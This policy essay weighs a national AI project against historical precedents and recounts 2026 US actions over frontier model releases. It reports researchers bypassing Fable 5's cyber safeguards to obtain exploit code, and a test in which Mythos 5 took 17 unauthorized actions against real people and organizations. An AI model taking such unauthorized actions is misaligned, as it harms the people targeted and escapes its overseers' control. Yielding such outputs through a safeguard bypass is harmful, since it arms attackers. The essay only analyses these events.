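The Army took charge of the atomic bomb program in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion at the time and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. More than 90 percent of the money went to building factories and producing uranium and plutonium, and the rest went to the weapons themselves.

General Leslie Groves directed the Manhattan Project, but contractors carried out most of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California ran Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

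Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had advantages that the head of a government AI project would lack. Few employers were competing for nuclear physicists during the war, and the atomic bomb had no commercial market. Today's AI researchers can choose among several rich companies, and hundreds of millions of people use those companies' products.

Secrecy failed at Los Alamos, where it mattered most. Two physicists there, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately gave Soviet agents details of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Even with those details, the Soviets had to build a reactor and produce their own plutonium, whereas someone who stole an AI model's weights could run the model as soon as they had enough chips. A single spy could therefore do more damage to an AI project.

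A reader replying to the essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* defended the nuclear comparison by arguing that both technologies have a difficult step that governments can monitor: enriching uranium for bombs and assembling a huge cluster of chips for AI. Electricity, aerospace and the internet had no such step. The argument is good for training a new frontier model but weaker for running a stolen one, which takes far fewer chips.

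### Atomic energy after the war

Congress kept the government's monopoly in peacetime. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave it ownership of the country's nuclear fuel and the plants that produced it. Companies could work on reactors only as contractors.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under a federal license, and the first nuclear plant funded entirely by private companies opened in Illinois in 1960. The government owned the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964.

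In 1946 Congress could create a monopoly without taking over an existing business, because there was no private nuclear power industry. Under a similar law for frontier AI, the government would take over products that people already use and companies that investors already own. The 1954 system is closer to what supporters of binding AI rules want. It had a serious flaw, though, because the commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies in 1974, after years of complaints that the commission put promotion ahead of regulation.

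### Laboratories that contractors run

The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one of them. The department pays for the buildings and machines and sets the mission. The staff work for the contractor, so the federal pay scale does not apply to them.

Glenn Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, calls this a successful model that advocates of public AI overlook. Lockwood is a supercomputing specialist who left a national laboratory's computing center for Microsoft. Contractors such as UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge, have worked with technology companies for decades. They also protect their staff from some of the government's problems. For example, the contractor that employed Lockwood at the laboratory kept paying salaries when Congress failed to pass a budget.

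A contractor-run laboratory is probably the most realistic form for a federal AI project, since it can do classified work and negotiate pay. But the existing laboratories buy their largest computers from industry. In July, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, announced that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build two new supercomputers for Los Alamos using Nvidia's technology (NNSA 2026). Lockwood also doubts that the laboratories' machines are reliable enough for frontier AI, and wants a laboratory to train a trillion-parameter model to completion instead of running a few steps and publishing a paper.

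### A vaccine and a website

Through Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, the federal government paid for Covid-19 vaccines without taking over a drug company. It backed several candidates at once and ordered doses before anyone knew which would work. Pfizer took no federal development money but had a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, while Moderna received both development money and orders. Regulators authorized both vaccines in December 2020.

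As in AI, the talent was private and the civilian market was huge. The government's money mattered because a company that built a factory before finishing its trials risked losing everything it spent. Investors already accept that kind of risk for frontier models, so labs need a federal guarantee less. Advance orders would do more for products that the market neglects, such as repairs to free software that thousands of hospitals use.

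Vaccines also have an agreed test of whether they work, the clinical trial, so officials could pay for success. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a very capable model is safe.

HealthCare.gov, the website for buying insurance under the Affordable Care Act, opened on October 1, 2013, and only six people enrolled on the first day. Dozens of contractors had built its parts, and no official was clearly responsible for making them work together. A small team that included engineers from technology companies repaired it within about two months, and more than 5 million people had chosen plans through it by the following spring.

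Sitaraman and Pascal, whose plan for public AI Lockwood criticized, see the launch as a failure of contracting and a reason for the government to hire its own experts. Lockwood replies that we can learn little about AI from an ordinary web service, because AI needs much rarer skills. That is true, but the officials failed at managing contractors, and the contractors on a national AI project would be much harder to manage.

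### Who owns the computers

Government and university laboratories once ran many of the leading AI computers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share of the global AI computing power in its data rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by the public sector, including universities, fell below 20 percent.

The gap between public and private computing power has probably widened since. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of public clusters had been growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and that of private clusters by a factor of 2.7. At those rates, a public share of 20 percent would fall to about 14 percent in a year. These figures are worldwide, so the US government's own share is smaller still.

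The difference in spending is even larger. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, the government's main program for using AI in science (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 alone (Clawdbytes, 2026). Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, Fortune reported in November in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Those commitments are almost 180 times the federal pledge, though they cover many years and Anthropic will need enormous revenue to meet them.

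### How large a national project could be

In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated the size of a national AI project in two ways, one of them based on spending. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of the country's annual output, which would be about $122 billion a year today. The Apollo program reached 0.8 percent, or $244 billion.

If the government spent at the Apollo program's rate for three years and put 80 percent of the money into hardware, it could buy enough chips to complete a training run of about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in 100 days. This estimate assumes that computing per dollar improves by 30 percent each year and that all the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed.

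The other calculation started from chip supply. If Nvidia's sales kept growing at their recent pace and one project took over the American share, that project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard AI chip, by the end of 2027. That would allow a training run of up to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. Epoch's headline figure, 2 × 10<sup>29</sup>, lies between the two results.

The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch thought the government could find the power by using gas plants already due to open in 2027 and giving the project priority under the Defense Production Act. Epoch also assumed plenty of money and political support. It left out possible delays, such as a war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of chips, or the months of experiments that usually come before a much larger training run.

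Companies now spend close to $1 trillion a year worldwide on AI capital investment, according to Epoch AI, which is about four times the Apollo-sized budget in this estimate and eight times the Manhattan-sized one. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If three-quarters of that computing power is in the United States, as in Epoch's earlier data, and it triples every year, the country will have the equivalent of 27 million H100s around the end of 2026, a year earlier than Epoch assumed for the project.

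An Apollo-sized budget would therefore no longer buy the government a lead. Matching $1 trillion a year would take more than 3 percent of the country's output, about four times Apollo's share. The government's remaining advantage is that it might be able to force companies to pool their computers. Epoch estimated that pooling would give one project four to five times the computing power of the largest single effort. This would work only if companies kept buying chips after the government took over the ones they had.

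### What the Genesis Mission has delivered

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade. The department can draw on about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, according to Sandia Lab News.

AIP, a federation of physics societies, pointed out that the order committed no funding. Lockwood described the order as redirecting existing investments. That December, the department announced the first awards, totaling $320 million, for projects mostly at national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*).

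The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists the results of the first year:

- 297 research projects at 369 institutions
- $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from companies and other partners
- the first of the mission's AI supercomputers, Lux, at Oak Ridge

Most of these are resources for research, not discoveries. One project is supposed to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electric grid in 24 hours, and another is supposed to speed up the design and licensing of nuclear plants. A year is too short to judge a ten-year goal, but the mission has not yet shown that it makes scientists more productive.

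Bringing Lux online in less than a year was an achievement for the department. The machine ranked 14th on the November TOP500 list of supercomputers and is one of two in a $1 billion deal with the chipmaker AMD (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). Public machines probably rank higher than they would on a complete list, because TOP500 includes only computers whose owners submit results, and many AI companies do not.

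The research awards are small by the standards of frontier labs. In October the Department of Energy announced $159 million for larger, second-phase projects (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports that there were twelve of these projects, so the average award was about $13 million. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations might cost $83 million in rented chips, so the average award would pay for roughly a sixth of one.

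The mission was not meant to compete with OpenAI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the government was "not going to design the new biggest machines" or build them, GovCIO Media reported. Nvidia is helping to build two more machines for Argonne National Laboratory.

The Genesis Mission's future depends on Congress. Its leader, Darío Gil, told Axios that it needs more research funding and a bipartisan law to last (2026, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*). But Kratsios said in July that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Gil has also rejected reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

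### The hiring problem

Lockwood thinks staffing is a bigger obstacle than money or machines. Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to hire "a more affordable mission-driven staff" to build and run public AI. Lockwood answers that leading AI researchers are never affordable by taxpayers' standards, and that the government would have to pay them more than the president, who earns $400,000. The main federal pay scale ends a little below $200,000, so a $10 million offer from a lab would equal the combined pay of about 50 people at the top of that scale.

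Lockwood thinks higher pay would not be enough to attract ambitious researchers. They also want a clear mission and colleagues who work as hard as they do, and they dislike waiting for every office to agree. Private data centers keep running when a legislature misses a deadline.

He also rejects the comparison with Apollo, because the government has led in technologies that nobody could sell, such as moon landings, while companies already have a strong incentive to invest in AI. In the later notes *government's role in AI*, Lockwood concludes that "the ship has sailed" on federal leadership, except in areas such as safety, security and AI for science.

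Sitaraman and Pascal anticipated some of these objections. They write that public AI would exist alongside private AI and serve needs that companies neglect, so it would not have to outdo them everywhere. They see the need to hire many new experts as an advantage, because the government has relied on outsiders for too long. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, accept that buying from companies is the fastest way to get AI, but worry that this leaves a government dependent on a few suppliers and less able to judge what it is buying. They cite a federal pilot program that offers researchers computing power, much of it donated by AI and cloud companies.

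Lockwood has the stronger argument about building frontier models, because the benefits of a hiring drive to the government don't explain why researchers would join. But events have favored Sitaraman and Pascal's argument about the government's dependence on private companies. Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever withheld an important product from the government over a political or policy difference, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic comes close to being an example.

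### Test, secure, fund or build?

Testing is the task best suited to the government. It costs far less than training a model, and officials know things that labs cannot legally find out for themselves. In 2025, for example, NNSA helped Anthropic develop a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. A November report by CNAS (2025) found that technical expertise was concentrated in a handful of companies, but that those companies lacked expertise in national security.

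The federal testing office, CAISI, is far too small to run AI development. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it in November as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff now report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

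In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. Britain started its equivalent in 2023 with £100 million. OpenAI spends $50 billion a year on computing, or more than $10 million every two hours. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A commentary in Federal News Network, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now. A few hundred well-paid specialists would greatly improve the government's ability to test AI, but they would not make a large difference if it tried to compete with the labs.

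The government can also help labs secure their models, because it knows how foreign spies operate. Sitaraman and Pascal go further and say that it is generally good at protecting dangerous materials and secrets, but its record with software is worse. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency. Attackers used one in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Lockwood errs in the other direction by claiming that frontier labs are at least as secure as classified data centers. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach its highest security level. Neither the government nor the labs have shown that they could protect model weights alone.

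The government can easily fund AI research, provided it does not try to outspend the labs. A study quoted in Lockwood's notes attributes a quarter of American businesses' productivity growth since the Second World War to government-funded research. Federal money would have the most effect where private investment is scarce, as in safety research and computing for universities. Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that the agency is setting up a center to expand researchers' access to computing power.

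The government can build specialized scientific models, but for now it could build a frontier model only by directing private companies to do the work. Buying or seizing a lab would not be enough. Its researchers could resign, and OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies and other suppliers, according to Epoch AI. To keep either lab running at full strength, officials would also need the cooperation of companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, or the legal power to commandeer their data centers.

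## How federal steering worked in 2026

Congress gave officials no new power over frontier models in 2026. The Trump administration still took one model off the market, delayed the general release of another and approved, by name, the organizations that could use a third. It used export controls, private requests and voluntary agreements, which makes the year a test of how well the government can direct private labs without new legislation.

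### Mythos and the change in policy

On April 7, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and said it would not release the model to the public. Mythos had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic instead gave the model to a group of organizations it called Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the members. Members could look for flaws in their own products before attackers had a similar tool.

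The administration had promised to leave the labs alone and was fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon's contract terms, but Anthropic's Mythos model made officials want to see such models early. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, led work on a new policy and met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), so officials could no longer treat the problem as limited to one company.

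Officials helped choose Anthropic's customers before any order gave them a role. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Glasswing began with 12 launch partners and that Anthropic added about 40 more American software companies in consultation with security agencies. Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 more organizations, many overseas, which the administration approved. *The Washington Post* reported that Anthropic later added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some news accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such link. The additions damaged officials' trust in Anthropic shortly before its next release.

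### The June 2 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. It told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

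- ask whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it
- work with officials to choose those partners, who would use the model to protect critical infrastructure

The definition depends only on cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered if it was poor at hacking. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so if officials took all 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks, the public would wait 44 days.

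An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A 90-day wait could have used up much of the short time a lab has to earn back a model's cost.

The order's licensing clause is narrower than many descriptions of it. It prevents anyone from reading "this section" of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and a third prevents companies from using the order to enforce any right in court. The order therefore did not create a licensing system, but it also did not stop agencies from using older laws to block a model, which the Commerce Department did ten days later.

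### Why officials restricted Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests, went on general sale. Anthropic had spent the previous weeks testing those safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government acted after learning of the researchers' report.

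The rest of the account relies heavily on unnamed sources. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes people on both sides. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports an additional motive.

| Claim | Who made it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem | Two people familiar with Amazon, in Herrera and Nolan | A Commerce official would not confirm or deny a similar report |
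| At least five other companies also called officials | Unnamed sources, in Axios | None reported |
| Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models | An Anthropic source, in Axios | An official described hours of talks earlier that day |
| Amodei refused to fix the problem | David Sacks, publicly | Anthropic said the problem was minor |
| A China-linked group had gained access to Mythos | One unnamed person, in Albergotti | Anthropic said officials did not raise this during the talks |
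| The NSA wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out | *The Washington Post*, cited by Herrera and Nolan | None reported |

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

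In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that the bypass was narrow, unlocking one kind of answer, and that no tester had found a universal bypass that unlocked many kinds. Anthropic wrote that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow bypass, no lab could release a new model.

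Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, replied that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer product on sale over safety. According to IAPP, a senior official told Politico that the administration used export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with Anthropic had failed.

The public evidence favors Anthropic on the technical question. Every model it later tested, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that network defenders need to ask. The Miami Herald reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking officials to lift the restrictions.

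Officials may have had classified evidence. They could also point to Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos. A security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) argued that a company that keeps calling its product a weapon should expect the government to believe it.

### Could export law reach a chatbot?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a license for a particular export. The department can send these letters without a public rulemaking, and had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate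 regulation allows license requirements when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

That regulation was an odd basis for an order that also covered Canada and Britain. A more basic problem is that people who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive the model. They send questions and get answers, while the weights stay on a guarded server. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department did not yet have the power to regulate it.

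The government's best reply is that a rival that collects enough of the model's answers can use them to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

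In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the department and considers its authority at least plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer to a would-be attacker might count as such information. But this argument supports controlling dangerous answers, and a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

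On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted it a week later.

### How the restriction ended

Lutnick eased the order in a second letter on June 26. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. For the next four days, officials openly decided which organizations could use an American company's model. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction until June 30, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Customers regained access on July 1.

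Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that CAISI, the federal testing office, tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that the restored model also refused basic biology questions.

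The remedy was therefore much narrower than the ban. Officials could have asked for the classifier by a deadline and left Fable 5 on sale, although Sacks says they did ask for a fix and Amodei refused. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of a standard way to assess such problems and of proportionate remedies.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. It would measure how much the bypass adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. If weaker public models could do the same work, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure. With a shared scale, both sides would have known on June 12 which facts mattered, though they would still have had to settle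 those facts.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. Early access alone might not prevent another shutdown, because officials had helped test Fable 5 before its release.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested the limited release and that the company had told officials who the partners were. It complained that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders, and said it should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI also had its own safety reasons for releasing the model in stages, since it was unsure how well its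 tests measured what the model could do.

TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* summarizes a report by The Information that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the administration would approve customers case by case. OpenAI's public statement did not go that far. Requiring officials' approval for each customer would give the government control over access, which is more than just telling officials who the customers are.

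CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Curi that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official rejected the term, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models. GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI had no legal duty to wait but waited until officials were satisfied.

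The GPT-5.6 request also divided the president's allies. Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic, but after this request he warned that the country was departing from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### Gold Eagle and the choice of partners

The June order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the administration launched on July 14 as Gold Eagle. Companies and agencies send it the flaws they find, often with AI's help. Gold Eagle checks that the flaws are real, keeps several teams from scanning the same software, and decides which repairs are most urgent, work that does not require the government to direct a lab. The White House (2026) described it as already operating, and CyberScoop reported that officials said it would use Mythos and other closed models.

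Three days later, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also decide who could use new frontier models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* repeats the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and according to Quartz (2026), only one of them described Gold Eagle's role. The White House responded that companies took part voluntarily and that it did not "provide approvals for AI releases".

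That denial does not fully address the report, because a government could let companies set release dates and still choose who gets access first. The June order gives officials a role in selecting trusted partners, but in a different section from the clearinghouse. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats the two programs as separate. The documents therefore show that officials wanted a say over partners and had one in the case of Mythos 5, but not that Gold Eagle could veto a company's list.

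### A framework that only the companies could read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. The order had classified the cyber benchmarks but not the framework. An official told Axios that even if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On August 4, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

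Outsiders know about the framework's contents from leaks. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Labs are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for release. During the review, their own employees would have limited access to the model, which could reduce the risk from internal use.

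The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. Their developers therefore avoid a review, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exclusion also means that the models that are hardest to withdraw are not reviewed.

Critics who usually disagree about AI policy all disliked the secrecy. Adam Thierer, who opposes licensing, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who wants binding rules, argued that a civilian agency should do the work in public. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the framework so Congress could use it to write legislation.

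### The September accord

The administration then took a more public step. On September 29, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord with President Trump. The accord's commitments include internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls. The president's AI task force, which Andrew Ferguson of the FTC co-chairs, oversees the work.

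Reuters reported on December 3 that the task force had set a deadline of December 31 for the companies to have their safety teams and auditors in place, and January 31, 2027, for the minimum standards. A company could easily meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, before anyone had examined a model.

The accord has no penalties, so a company that missed a deadline would only be breaking a promise. The government could still apply pressure indirectly through Ferguson's FTC, which might argue that a company that advertised its commitment to the accord and then ignored it had deceived consumers. The FTC would have to prove that the promise misled customers, which would be harder than enforcing a law that required an audit.

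### Did the interventions prevent harm?

No public evidence shows that the Fable 5 order stopped an attack. If weaker models on sale could do the same work, losing Fable 5 did little to hinder criminals. Defenders were also affected, because the Glasswing partners went two weeks without Mythos 5. But a successful intervention might leave no visible evidence, and classified information could change this assessment.

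The better evidence of benefit is that defenders got a head start. Software makers could use Mythos to repair flaws before similar models became widely available, though Anthropic began this itself. Gold Eagle could extend the benefit to hospitals and small utilities, but its launch announcement included no figures for completed repairs.

The administration also focused more on what customers might do with a model than on what the model might do by itself. In July, weeks after officials allowed Mythos 5 to return, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 17 unauthorized actions by the model against real people and organizations during cyber tests. The institute had switched off important safeguards, so the result does not show how Mythos 5 would behave for ordinary customers. But blocking Amazon's technique did not address this danger, and a review just before release would not have prevented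 the intrusions that several labs' models carried out during internal testing.

### Could a company get an explanation or appeal?

The government did poorly on both counts. It did not explain the danger in its first letter and never published its evidence. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He also said there had been no interagency review because this type of letter does not require one. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members had already asked for answers and called the order a significant new use of export controls.

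Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing. It sent technical staff to Washington, changed its product and made promises about future models. A lawsuit would have been slow, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law that courts usually apply when they review federal agencies. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its powers, as Legion did. OpenAI had even less basis for an appeal, because officials had only made a request.

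On the day of the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but argues that Congress should require disclosure and court review.

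### How much did releases slow?

The known delays were short. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release. If a lab recovers most of a model's cost in 20 weeks, those delays took up about 13 and 9 percent of that time. The actual losses were probably smaller, since both companies kept selling older models. By late September, OpenAI was already selling another generation of models, and it decided on its own to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra that month.

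The uncertainty may have done more harm than the delays. Anthropic had filed to go public, and a $965 billion valuation is hard to justify if officials can remove the company's best product in an afternoon. A fixed 30-day review would take longer than either intervention, but a lab could plan for it.

### Was it voluntary?

"Voluntary" was accurate for the June framework and the September accord, which no company had a legal duty to join. It was wrong for Fable 5, because Lutnick's letter warned of civil and criminal penalties. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) described the order as the licensing that the administration had said it would not introduce.

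GPT-5.6 falls in between. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, but the company made it two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Altman called the limited launch "bad news". The clearest evidence of pressure comes from Kessler's on-the-record appearance in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the order.

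The Center for American Progress concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only" and that the president has taken control of frontier releases. The first claim is fair for labs whose models can hack as well as Mythos. The second is overstated because the administration publicly blocked only one company's models and might have lost in court. Google gave officials early access to a cyber model in July with no reported dispute. A lab with a less capable model could probably have ignored the framework, but without published thresholds it could not be certain that its model fell below the cutoff.

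## Who would check the government?

The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 before any court ruled on them. Two federal courts did rule on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and they disagreed. That dispute is the best evidence so far of what might restrain a government with more power over AI.

### Two limits in a contract

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic later offered them a special version, Claude Gov, under looser terms than other customers get. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human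 decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it could not see how the military used Claude. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, did not treat the limits as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every AI contract, not just Anthropic's.

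The law allows some uses of AI that Anthropic would not. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons, and agencies can buy Americans' location records from data brokers. A team of analysts might be able to study a few hundred people with these records, but AI could do it for millions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Congress had not written existing law with surveillance on that scale in mind. He also thought Claude was too unreliable to operate weapons without human control.

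### The Pentagon's case

A company that sells the Air Force a jet does not choose the jet's targets, and Hegseth did not think a software company should either. The Pentagon was asking only for uses that the law allows, and it thought Anthropic wanted to add its own rules to those in the law.

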